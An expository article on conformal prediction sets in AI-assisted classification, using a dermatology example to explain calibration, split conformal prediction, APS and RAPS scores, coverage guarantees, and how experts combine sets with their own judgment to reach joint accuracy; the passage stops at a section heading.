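# Conformal prediction sets in AI-assisted classification: effects on expert trust and joint accuracy

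## The problem of checking an AI classification

In AI-assisted classification, a person sorts cases into categories with the help of a machine-learning model's output and remains responsible for the final answer. Medical imaging is the standard example. A dermatologist looks at a photograph of a dark spot on a patient's back, and five diagnoses are possible: an ordinary mole, melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, a seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless wart-like growth) or a dermatofibroma (a harmless firm nodule). The model classifies the spot as a mole, and the screen shows "83%" beside that diagnosis. The dermatologist had been leaning towards melanoma. A biopsy would settle the matter but leave a scar and cause some days of worry, and skipping it would be a grave mistake if the model is wrong.

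Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces the single label on the screen with a set of plausible labels. Developers choose in advance how often such sets contain the true label. Whether showing a set helps depends on what information the single label lacks.

### What the score means

A classifier takes an input, here a photograph, and outputs one number for each label on a fixed list. In a neural network, these raw numbers are called logits and can take any value. A last step, the softmax function, converts them into positive shares that add up to 1. The softmax score of label k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all labels j, where z_k is the logit of label k. Suppose the logits are 4 for the mole, 2 for melanoma, and 1, 0 and −1 for the rest. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4, 2.7, 1.0 and 0.4, which add up to 66.1. The softmax scores are therefore 83% for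 the mole (54.6/66.1), 11% for melanoma, and 6% for the other three labels combined.

The formula would turn any five numbers into shares that look like probabilities, so that appearance is no evidence that the model is right in 83% of such cases. A calibrated model would be right that often. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions that each have a score of 0.8. If the model is calibrated, about 80 of them are correct. Formally, P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true label and P̂ the score of the predicted label. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It groups cases into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its share of correct answers, giving more weight to bins with more cases.

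Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their time were mostly overconfident. They suggested a cause but did not claim to have proved it. Training lowers a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the score on the true label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the penalty by pushing those scores towards 1, but accuracy on new cases does not keep pace. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 categories, had an expected calibration error of 16.5%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%. This method divides all logits by one number, the temperature, which developers fit on labelled cases outside the training data. With a temperature of 2, the dermatologist's 83% would become 55%, although the mole would still come first and the photograph and network would be the same.

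That finding dates from 2017 and does not hold for every network since. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image classifiers and found that several newer designs were both accurate and well calibrated. But calibration generally got worse under distribution shift, when the cases in use differ from those used for calibration. In medicine, a new camera or a different hospital is enough to cause a shift. Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026), in *MVC-Bench*, adapted a general-purpose image model to grade diabetic eye disease. Its calibration error was 4.4% in tests without a shift and 33.7% on photographs from other sources, while its accuracy fell from 69% to 33%. They also found that some models were underconfident, with scores lower than their success rate, so a user cannot correct the scores by subtracting a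 fixed amount from each.

Models that answer questions about an image in words are also overconfident. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested open models of 2 to 38 billion parameters on medical questions. Qwen3-VL-32B had an average confidence of 95% but an accuracy of 65%. They measured confidence by the agreement among 20 sampled answers, not by a softmax score, and the figures may not apply to the largest current systems.

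Better calibration would help the dermatologist only to a limited extent, because calibration is a property of groups of cases rather than individual ones. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Standard corrections such as Platt scaling preserve the order of the scores, as Byun and colleagues point out, so a wrong answer that scored higher than a right one will still score higher after the correction.

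Softmax shares also have to add up to 1 over the labels on the list, so a photograph of a sixth condition still yields five shares, and one of them may be large. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, quote a radiologist with a similar complaint: "The software will never say that it doesn't know." The true label is sometimes disputed too. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that physicians may disagree about the same image, and "correct" in a study then means agreement with the dataset's reference label.

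### Accept, check or override

The dermatologist can accept the model's label as final, override it with another label, or check it by getting more evidence, such as a closer look under magnification, the patient's history, a colleague's opinion, or a biopsy. Accepting risks adopting a wrong label, and overriding risks discarding a right one. Checking a label that was right risks wasted effort, including an unnecessary procedure. A check can also be inconclusive, in which case the dermatologist must still accept or override the label.

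An expert who checked every case thoroughly would catch many of the model's errors but save no work. AI assistance is worthwhile only if the expert mostly checks cases the model is likely to get wrong. A label alone doesn't identify those cases, and a miscalibrated confidence score can direct the expert to the wrong ones.

Researchers distinguish experts' trust in a model from their reliance on its output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 empirical studies, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) describes trust in clinical settings as a willingness to accept vulnerability under uncertainty, based on what one expects of the system. Of the 57 studies in that review that measured trust, 41 used self-reports such as rating scales.

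An expert's trust rating for a model is weak evidence of how much they rely on it when making decisions. A dermatologist with a full waiting room may repeatedly accept labels from a model they consider mediocre, while a colleague who rates the same model highly may still biopsy every dark spot.

Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. These definitions need slight changes for sets of labels, since a set can include the correct label alongside incorrect ones. We can't identify either problem just from whether the expert and model agree. A dermatologist who thought "mole" before looking at the screen and writes "mole" afterwards may have ignored the model. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed record one decision before the model's output appears and another after it.

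### Joint accuracy and complementarity

Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct when the expert decides with the model's help. The counts below are invented and describe 100 photographs. For each photograph, the dermatologist forms a first opinion, sees the model's label and then decides.

| First opinion | Model's label | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
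|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| right | wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| wrong | wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| **All cases** | | **100** | **80** | **20** |

Out of 100 cases, the dermatologist alone is right in 72, the model alone in 82, and the two together in 80. The model's help raises the dermatologist's accuracy by eight points, but the clinic would make two fewer mistakes by using the model's labels alone.

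Complementarity means that the expert and model together are more accurate than either alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) calls this "complementary team performance". Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call it "synergy" and use "human augmentation" for a team that beats the human alone. The table shows augmentation without synergy, because the team is more accurate than the expert alone but not more accurate than the model alone.

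In the cases where the two disagreed, the dermatologist overrode the model correctly six times and wrongly eight times, so the team got two fewer cases right than the model. The dermatologist accepted the model's answer correctly twelve times and wrongly four times, so the team got eight more right than the dermatologist alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general rule for yes-or-no decisions. If the model is more accurate than the human, and the final decision always follows an answer on which both agree, the team beats both exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones. The same comparison works with five diagnoses as long as the team is right whenever both are right and wrong whenever both are wrong, as in the table. It does not count cases where both are wrong at first but the model's label prompts the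 dermatologist to think of a third, correct diagnosis.

On these counts, the dermatologist would get 82 cases right by accepting every label and 92 by settling every disagreement correctly. The possible gain over the model comes entirely from the ten cases that the dermatologist gets right and the model gets wrong. It shrinks if the model improves on those cases or if the two come to make the same mistakes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a comparable limit in a mathematical model of advice, where complementarity is possible only while the AI is strong enough to help but not so strong that bypassing the human gives better results. That range narrows as the human's and the AI's information overlaps more.

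Vaccaro and colleagues grant that augmentation is useful to measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Elsewhere, one could use either the expert or the model, whichever is better. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object to treating complementarity as a gold standard. They argue that it can be established only afterwards, against known answers, so it can't guide a dermatologist's decision about the patient in the room. It is also relative, so a poor expert and a poor model can achieve it, and it ignores both the size of the gain and the time spent to get it. These objections are good reasons to report more than one number, but they hardly justify leaving out the model's own accuracy, as many studies do. Strong and colleagues found that, of 67 diagnostic studies comparing clinicians with and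 without AI, 36 also reported how the AI performed alone. In the rest, a reader cannot tell whether clinicians using AI did better than the AI alone.

Knowing when to override the model is also a skill, and people may need practice to acquire it. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed and found that only 10 had any condition in which participants learned the correct answer after a case. A dermatologist who never hears the biopsy results has little chance to find out where the model tends to fail.

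### A set of labels in place of one

In the table, the dermatologist sees one label whether the case is easy or hard. A set can vary in size from case to case. It might contain mole and melanoma for the dark spot, only mole for a clearer photograph, and four of the five labels for a blurred one. A conformal set includes labels based on a threshold that the developers compute from labelled cases outside the training data, so that the sets contain the true label at a chosen rate, say 90%, across many cases.

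Physicians already work with lists of this sort. A differential diagnosis lists the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, and the physician shortens it through history, examination and tests. A set containing both mole and melanoma also leaves a specific question that a biopsy can answer. Campagner and colleagues likewise recommend that systems suggest alternative hypotheses for the user to consider instead of providing only a final label.

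A conformal set is only partly like a physician's differential diagnosis. A physician may keep an improbable disease on the differential because missing it would be fatal, whereas the basic conformal method includes labels based only on their scores, regardless of the harm of missing them. A physician can also think of a condition that is not among the model's five labels. However, a conformal set has a stated error rate, which a differential diagnosis lacks.

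A set also leaves the dermatologist with more to do, because two labels don't give a single answer to accept. The second label may lead the dermatologist to order a biopsy that "83% mole" would have discouraged, and find a melanoma. But it may just as well make the dermatologist doubt a correct first opinion. If the true label is missing from the set, the dermatologist may also be slower to think of it.

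To find out which of these effects is larger, researchers have to test whether sets change how much experts trust a model and how they rely on it, and whether sets raise joint accuracy compared with the expert alone, the model alone, and an expert who sees a single label. The two results could differ, since experts might like sets better, or follow them more often, and still make as many mistakes as before.

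## How a conformal set is built and what it guarantees

Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed conformal prediction in the 1990s (Bellotti and Zhao, *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, 2025). Most applications use a version from 2002 called split conformal prediction, which works with a trained classifier without changing it. The method only needs labelled cases that developers kept out of the training data, which is why it is called "split".

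### From calibration sample to set

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a version of the procedure that takes only a few lines of code. Below, "probability" means the model's softmax score, whether or not it is calibrated.

1. Choose the error rate α, the share of cases in which the set may miss the true label, and set aside n labelled cases as the calibration sample.
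2. For each calibration case, compute the conformal score s = 1 − (the model's probability for the true label). A high score means that the true label fitted the case badly according to the model.
3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new case, compute 1 − probability for every label on the list, and include each label that scores no higher than the threshold.

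Suppose a clinic has 19 photographs with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy, and chooses α = 0.1. The sorted scores, invented for this example, are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.42, 0.50, 0.58, 0.66, 0.75 and 0.93. Since 20 × 0.9 = 18, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, 0.75. A label therefore enters a set if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.25. Three new photographs then get these sets:

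| Photograph | Mole | Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma | Seborrhoeic keratosis | Dermatofibroma | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | mole |
| B | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 | mole, melanoma |
| C | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | (empty) |

At α = 0.05 the threshold is the 19th score, 0.93, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.07 to be included. Photograph A keeps its one label, B gets three, and C goes from none to all five. The dark spot that the model gave an 83% probability of being a mole and 11% of being melanoma would get only "mole" at α = 0.1 but both labels at α = 0.05. At α = 0.01 the threshold would be the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which doesn't exist, so it is set to infinity and every photograph gets all five labels. The clinic would need at least 99 calibration cases to get a finite threshold at that error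 rate. Even with plenty of cases, a lower error rate tends to mean larger sets, and requiring 100% coverage would generally put every label in every set, as Bellotti and Zhao point out.

### What an empty set means

Photograph C is the hardest of the three, yet it has the smallest set, an empty one. This means only that none of the five diagnoses reached the cut-off, but a user could easily take the blank space on the screen to mean that the patient is healthy or that all five are ruled out. An empty set also always misses the true label, so it counts toward the errors that α permits.

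The simple score produces such sets because it keeps the average set small. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, proved that a single cut-off on the true probabilities, if they were known, would give the smallest average set at a given coverage. Covering photograph C reliably would take four or five labels, which is more than it takes to miss that case and cover several easier ones.

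Empty sets can also arise when a photograph fits none of the classes, or when α is higher than the task requires. If a model's top label is right in 93% of cases, one label per case already gives 93% coverage. With α = 0.1 and a large calibration sample, coverage falls to about 90%, and with this score that can happen only if some sets exclude even the top label, leaving them empty. Consistent with this, Boman (2026) finds in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* that empty sets become rare as the error rate falls.

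Sadinle and colleagues offer two remedies for empty sets. The first fills each empty set with the label an ordinary classifier would choose. Adding labels can't reduce coverage, but the set for photograph C would then contain only "mole", like the set for photograph A, and the dermatologist would lose the warning that an empty set gives. The second lowers the cut-offs gradually until no set is empty, which can show more of the ambiguity but makes other sets larger. Photograph C would still get only "mole" if the cut-off stopped at 0.22. A message such as "no diagnosis reached the cut-off" would be more informative than either result.

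### The coverage guarantee

The marginal coverage theorem gives a lower and an upper bound:

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1)

Coverage is the probability that C(X), the conformal set for a new case X, contains the true label Y. With α = 0.1, coverage lies between 90% and 95% for 19 calibration cases, and between 90% and 90.2% for 500. The upper bound also requires that no two scores are equal, which developers can ensure by adding a tiny amount of random noise to them.

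The probability in the theorem averages over both the calibration sample and the new case, so coverage after any one calibration can differ somewhat from the target, especially if the sample is small. Boman is right that the theorem does not support a probability claim about a specific patient's set, such as Bellotti and Zhao's interpretation that a 95% set of diseases B and D means the disease is one of the two "with 95% probability". The set for photograph C, for example, has no chance of containing the true diagnosis.

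The theorem's one assumption about the data is exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines cases Z₁, …, Zₘ as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering, meaning that all orders are equally likely. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. So do draws without replacement from a finite archive of patient files, although these are not independent. A distribution shift, such as a change of camera, violates it. Calibrating on the training photographs can also violate it, because a model usually gives the true labels of those photographs higher probabilities than the true labels of new ones.

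The proof ranks the 19 calibration scores together with the score of the new photograph's true label, which nobody knows yet. If the 20 cases are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions in the ranking. The set contains the true label exactly when the new score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score. This happens in 18 of the 20 positions, so the probability is 90%. In general the probability is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1). Rounding up keeps this at or above 1 − α and adds less than 1/(n+1).

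The argument uses only the order of the scores. It doesn't require a formula for how diagnoses depend on photographs, or a model that is accurate or calibrated. A bad model gives bad scores to calibration cases and new cases alike, so the new score is still equally likely to take any position in the order.

A bad model makes the sets larger. If the scores were random noise, each of the five diagnoses would enter a set about 90% of the time, and the average set would hold 4.5 labels. The coverage guarantee would still hold, but the sets would be useless. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) notes that coverage holds for any conformal score, while average set size depends on the quality of the score and on the classifier's accuracy and calibration. Developers therefore compare conformal methods mainly by set size at equal coverage.

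### Adaptive and regularized scores

The simple score uses the same cut-off for easy and hard cases. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, this tends to give hard groups of cases less coverage than the target and easy groups more. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) proposed a different score to reduce this problem. The method is now called adaptive prediction sets (APS).

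Adaptive prediction sets (APS) are based on an imaginary classifier whose probabilities are exactly right. With such a classifier, one could get 90% coverage on every case by adding labels from most to least probable until their total probability reached 90%. Real classifiers' probabilities are less accurate, so APS uses the calibration sample to choose the stopping point. For example, sets might need to hold 93% of the model's probability to contain the true label 90% of the time.

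The APS score of a label is its own probability plus the probabilities of all labels ranked above it. In photograph B, the mole scores 0.46, melanoma 0.79 (0.46 + 0.33), basal cell carcinoma 0.91, and the other two labels 0.97 and 1.00. As before, the developers score the true labels in the calibration sample, find the threshold, and include every label that scores no higher than the threshold. If the threshold were 0.95, photograph B would get three labels and photograph C, with scores of 0.22, 0.43, 0.63, 0.82 and 1.00, would get four.

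This plain rule can still return an empty set, but for the opposite reason. If a photograph had a probability of 0.97 for the mole, the first label would already take the total past the threshold, so the set would include no labels. Angelopoulos and Bates avoid this by also including the label that takes the total past the threshold, which makes sets one label longer than in this example. Romano and colleagues instead count only a random fraction of the label's own probability, which brings coverage closer to the target. Their sets can occasionally be empty, and the same photograph may get different sets if the software draws a new random number each time.

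APS works less well when the list of labels is long. A classifier with 1,000 categories gives tiny probabilities to hundreds of them, and the order of these is mostly chance. If the true label is sometimes among them, the threshold has to be high enough to take in many of its neighbours. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, addressed this with regularized adaptive prediction sets, or RAPS. They add a penalty to the APS score:

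RAPS score = APS score + λ × max(0, rank − k_reg)

The rank is 1 for the most probable label, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and k_reg is the number of labels that escape it. With k_reg = 2 and λ = 0.1, the third label's score rises by 0.1, the fourth's by 0.2 and the fifth's by 0.3. Developers must then recompute the threshold, which might come out at 0.98. The three photographs would get sets of these sizes:

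| Photograph | Simple score, threshold 0.75 | APS, threshold 0.95 | RAPS, threshold 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 3 |

In this example, APS restores the expected order, with the largest set for the hardest photograph, but even the clear photograph A now gets a second label. RAPS removes one label each from B and C, which leaves A and B with sets of the same size. A stronger penalty would make all the sets more similar in size.

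The effect is much larger on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. Angelopoulos and colleagues measured average set sizes at 90% coverage for nine classifiers, four of which appear below. They also measured the top-k list, the model's k highest-ranked labels.

| Classifier | Accuracy of top label | Top-k list | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 2.42 | 19.7 | 2.00 |
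| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 2.63 | 10.4 | 2.11 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 5.72 | 16.2 | 4.43 |
| Inception | 69.5% | 6.30 | 89.1 | 5.32 |

ResNeXt-101 was the most accurate of these classifiers, but its APS sets were nearly twice as large as those of ResNet-152, which shows how much noise among improbable labels affects set size. These classifiers are old, and newer ones would give different set sizes. The accuracy of ResNeXt-101 fell to 67.8% on ImageNet-V2, a newer and harder collection of test photographs. After recalibration on such photographs, RAPS still reached 89.9% coverage, but the average set grew from 2.00 to 6.18 labels.

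### Why a top-k list can have the same coverage

A top-k list is a kind of conformal set. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes rank among the usual conformal scores. Under this score, a true label that the model ranks third gets a 3. If the 18th smallest of the 19 calibration scores is 2, the threshold is 2 and each new photograph gets the model's two highest-ranked labels. The proof still applies, so these lists contain the true label at least 90% of the time.

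But all three photographs would get the same list, "mole, melanoma". The dermatologist couldn't tell from the list that the model gives the mole 90% in A but barely separates the five diagnoses in C. The list therefore wouldn't show when the second diagnosis deserves attention.

Developers also have less control over the error rate of a top-k list, because k must be a whole number and coverage jumps from one k to the next. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, therefore fixed k at 3, measured how often the lists missed the true label, and used that rate as α for their RAPS sets. In a task with 20 kinds of everyday object, the top-3 lists had 95.0% coverage on new cases, and the conformal sets had 94.1% with an average of 1.68 labels. In a task with ten emotions in online comments, the lists had 94.4% coverage, and the sets had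 91.8% with an average of 2.49 labels.

Conformal sets are not always shorter, as the APS column above shows. But Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that with a strong enough penalty (λ = 1 and a suitable k_reg), every RAPS set lies within the shortest top-k list that reaches the target on the calibration sample.

Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, provide some theoretical support for reading a larger set as a sign of greater uncertainty. They prove that when a classifier receives additional information, the set shrinks by an amount between two generalized measures of information, apart from errors due to the model and the limited sample. They checked the theory in 11 classification settings.

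Set size still depends on the model's probabilities, including its mistaken ones. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows two images to which a network gave top softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.998. The network classified the first image correctly but ranked the true label of the second 27th. With the simple score and the 0.25 cut-off, both images would get a singleton, a set with one label.

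### Smaller sets at the same coverage

Conformal sets can be impractically long when there are many labels. In MIT CSAIL's *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings*, the researcher Divya Shanmugam gives the example of a model that returns 200 of 10,000 possible species to meet a strong guarantee. Developers can shorten such sets by improving the conformal score or the probabilities used to compute it.

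Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, improved the classifier's probabilities without retraining it. They used test-time augmentation, which runs the classifier on several altered copies of an image, such as flipped, shifted or higher-contrast versions, and combines the outputs. They used 20% of the held-out labelled images to learn how much weight to give each alteration, and the other 80% to compute the conformal threshold. Using the same images for both could break exchangeability.

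They compared RAPS sets with and without the method, using a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of 10,000 species. The average numbers of labels were:

| Error rate α | ImageNet, RAPS | ImageNet, with augmentation | iNaturalist, RAPS | iNaturalist, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37.8 | 31.2 | 61.4 | 53.2 |
| 0.05 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

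Sets shrank by 10% on average across the experiments, with no loss of coverage, and by 14% on artificially corrupted images. Only 3% of the sets that shrank involved a correction to the model's first choice. More often, the true label moved up from far down the ranking, for example from 200th to 100th place, so fewer wrong labels had to enter the set before it.

The method needs several runs of the classifier for each image, and Shanmugam and colleagues tested it only on images. It helped little on a smaller dataset of 200 bird categories, perhaps because there were fewer images to learn from. Its practical value may also be limited on ImageNet. In the table, the ImageNet sets at α = 0.1 were already short and shrank by about a quarter of a label, while at α = 0.01 a user would still see about 31 labels instead of 38.

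Akhavan Attar and colleagues changed the score instead. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, since adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Their method recovers this level through the free energy, which in its basic form is −log Σ exp(z_k), summed over the logits z_k. High logits, which are typical of familiar images, give low energy. The method multiplies the conformal scores by a factor that grows as the energy falls, so familiar images get smaller sets and unfamiliar images get larger ones. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the average RAPS set from 8.2 labels to 6.2 at α = 0.05 but left it at 3.1 at α = 0.1.

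Full conformal prediction avoids reserving a separate calibration sample by using all the labelled data for both fitting and calibration, but it has to refit the model for every candidate label of every new case. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, reduced the work by first discarding unlikely labels with a quick conformal predictor and refitting only for the rest. They report compact sets and more stable coverage than with split methods on benchmarks including ImageNet.

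Minimising the average set size may not be best for every use. A dermatologist can accept a set with one label (a singleton) but has to choose between two labels, so going from two labels to one may save more work than going from eight to seven. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a score that favours singletons. This score often reduced the share of sets that were not singletons by a large fraction, such as 20%, while only slightly increasing the average set size.

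## How an expert can use a set to accept, check or override

A dermatologist shown a conformal set can accept it by choosing one of its labels, check it by looking for evidence that distinguishes those labels, or override it by choosing a label outside the set. If the set has several labels, the coverage guarantee does not determine which one to choose.

### Coverage and the expert's choice

Joint accuracy depends on how often the sets contain the true label and on how well the expert chooses:

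J = c·a + (1 − c)·b

Here J is joint accuracy and c is coverage. The expert's accuracy is a in cases where the set contains the true label, and b in cases where it does not. The formula only sorts the cases into two groups, so it holds for any expert and any kind of set. Two invented systems show how the terms trade off:

| Coverage c | Accuracy a, true label in set | Accuracy b, true label not in set | Joint accuracy J |
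|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.760 + 0.005 = 0.765 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.792 + 0.010 = 0.802 |

With the lower coverage, the set omits the true label in five more cases per hundred. But the sets are shorter, and the expert chooses correctly in 88% of the covered cases instead of 80%. Joint accuracy rises by 3.7 points, and it would have risen as long as the expert chose correctly in more than about 84% of covered cases. Lower coverage can therefore raise joint accuracy if shorter sets are easier to choose from, so the best α depends on the expert.

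If a, the expert's accuracy on covered cases, rises when coverage is lowered, that is weak evidence that shorter sets are easier to use. Lowering coverage also removes cases from the covered group. These cases tend to be hard for the model, and many will be hard for the expert too. A dermatologist who ignored the sets would therefore have a higher a at lower coverage, even though joint accuracy, J, would stay the same. Comparisons between systems should be based on J.

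*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two simulated users at opposite extremes. The "expert verifier" always finds the true label if the set contains it, so a = 1. The "random guesser" picks a label from the set at random, so a is 1 divided by the number of labels. Both are always wrong when the set omits the true label, so b = 0. Suppose going from two labels per set to three raises coverage from 90% to 95%. The verifier's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, while the guesser's falls from 45% to 32%. The verifier would do best if every set contained all five diagnoses, which is the same as having no model. A real dermatologist is somewhere between the two, and can also be right when the set omits the true label.

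### Several strategies for one set

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the best way to use a conformal set is not fully defined. Coverage describes the sets over many cases, but the best decision in one case depends on the expert's goals, the consequences of each mistake and what else the expert knows. The blog post *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024) had already argued that what an uncertainty estimate means depends on how it is used and on the alternatives.

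Hullman and colleagues formalise several strategies a person might follow. The table applies four of them to a dermatologist whose first opinion is basal cell carcinoma and who then sees the set "mole, melanoma".

| Strategy | How the dermatologist uses the set | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | Compares the first opinion with the set | Re-examines the spot, because the opinion is not in the set |
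| Constrain | Drops every label outside the set | Chooses whichever of mole and melanoma looks more likely |
| Guess | Treats the labels in the set as equally good | Picks one of the two at random |
| Worst case | Considers the worst result of each option over the labels in the set | Orders a biopsy, in case it is a melanoma |

Constraining is a good strategy if the dermatologist's opinions are mostly wrong when they fall outside the set, but it guarantees an error whenever the set lacks the true label (b = 0). Verifying allows a correct answer in those cases, but the dermatologist must decide how much weight to give an opinion outside the set.

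Overall coverage is a poor guide to whether an expert should override a set. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that sets contain the true diagnosis in 90 of 100 cases, and that a dermatologist's first opinion falls outside the set in 16. Of those 16, the opinion is right in 5, the set contains the true diagnosis in 9, and both are wrong in 2. Coverage in these cases is therefore only 9 in 16, or 56%. A dermatologist who gave up the first opinion because of the 90% figure would be applying the rate for all patients to a group where it doesn't hold. To find the right rate, the clinic would have to record first opinions and compare them with biopsy results.

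### Sets and calibrated probabilities

With calibrated probabilities, a user can assign each possible result a utility, a number for how good it is, and take the action with the highest average utility under those probabilities. Simeone (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that this is the best policy on average among those based on the model's output alone. A prediction set has no comparable rule for a user who wants the best average result, because very different probabilities can produce the same set.

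Suppose that the dark spot has an 83% score for mole and 11% for melanoma, as before, and that an unnecessary biopsy does 1 unit of harm and a missed melanoma 20. If the probabilities are calibrated, skipping the biopsy does 0.11 × 20 = 2.2 units of harm on average, and ordering one does 0.89 × 1 = 0.89. The dermatologist should therefore order a biopsy here, and whenever the probability of melanoma exceeds about 5%. But at α = 0.1 the conformal set for this spot contained only "mole", because the cut-off for including a label was a probability of 25%. A dermatologist who accepted that set would skip a biopsy that should be ordered.

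A user can work out the set from all five probabilities and the threshold, but can't recover the probabilities from the set. An ideal user therefore can't do better with the set than with the probabilities and threshold.

The comparison is less one-sided in practice, because the probabilities must meet a strict standard of calibration. Under Simeone's definition, each diagnosis must occur as often as its probability indicates among all patients who receive the same full list of probabilities. A clinic can hardly check this directly, because few patients share the same five numbers, but it can check coverage by counting how many sets contain the true label. Uninformative conformal sets are also easy to recognize because they contain nearly every label, while calibrated probabilities can be uninformative without looking it.

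### Knowledge that the model lacks

The dermatologist may know that the spot has changed shape in three months, that the patient's mother had melanoma, or how the skin feels, none of which is in the photograph. An expert's private knowledge is any information relevant to the diagnosis that the model did not receive.

Such knowledge can be very useful. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the image alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI model's probabilities, or with both. The history, which included the treating doctor's reason for the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results, improved their assessments. Agarwal and colleagues measured quality by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because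 most of the conditions have no definitive test. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compares radiologists' written reports with five image models and finds that the reports and the models each contain useful information that the other lacks.

An expert who sees probabilities can combine them with private knowledge using Bayes' rule. Photograph B had a probability of 0.33 for melanoma and 0.46 for mole, so the odds of melanoma against mole are 0.33/0.46, or about 0.72. If recent change is four times as common in melanomas as in moles, the dermatologist multiplies the odds by 4 and gets 2.9, which makes melanoma about 74% likely, assuming the spot is one of the two. The set "mole, melanoma" alone gives no starting odds to multiply. Starting from even odds would be a guess, and the order of the labels on the screen gives at most a hint.

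This calculation assumes that, for a given diagnosis, the new evidence is independent of what the model used. If the dermatologist's evidence were the irregular border of the spot, which the model also saw, multiplying the odds would count the border twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls this mistake correlation neglect and compares it with the marginal value of the AI's information, which is the most a person could gain from the AI beyond what they already know. If the overlap between the two sources is moderate and the AI is weak, double counting can outweigh this value, and the person decides worse with the AI than without it.

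The marginal value can also be larger than the value of the AI alone. For a very rare disease, the physician's findings and the AI's may each leave the diagnosis too unlikely to justify treatment, but together make it likely enough. An expert who sees a rare disease in a set would need to know whether the model included it because of evidence the expert already had, and neither a set nor a list of probabilities contains that information.

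### Deciding by the worst case

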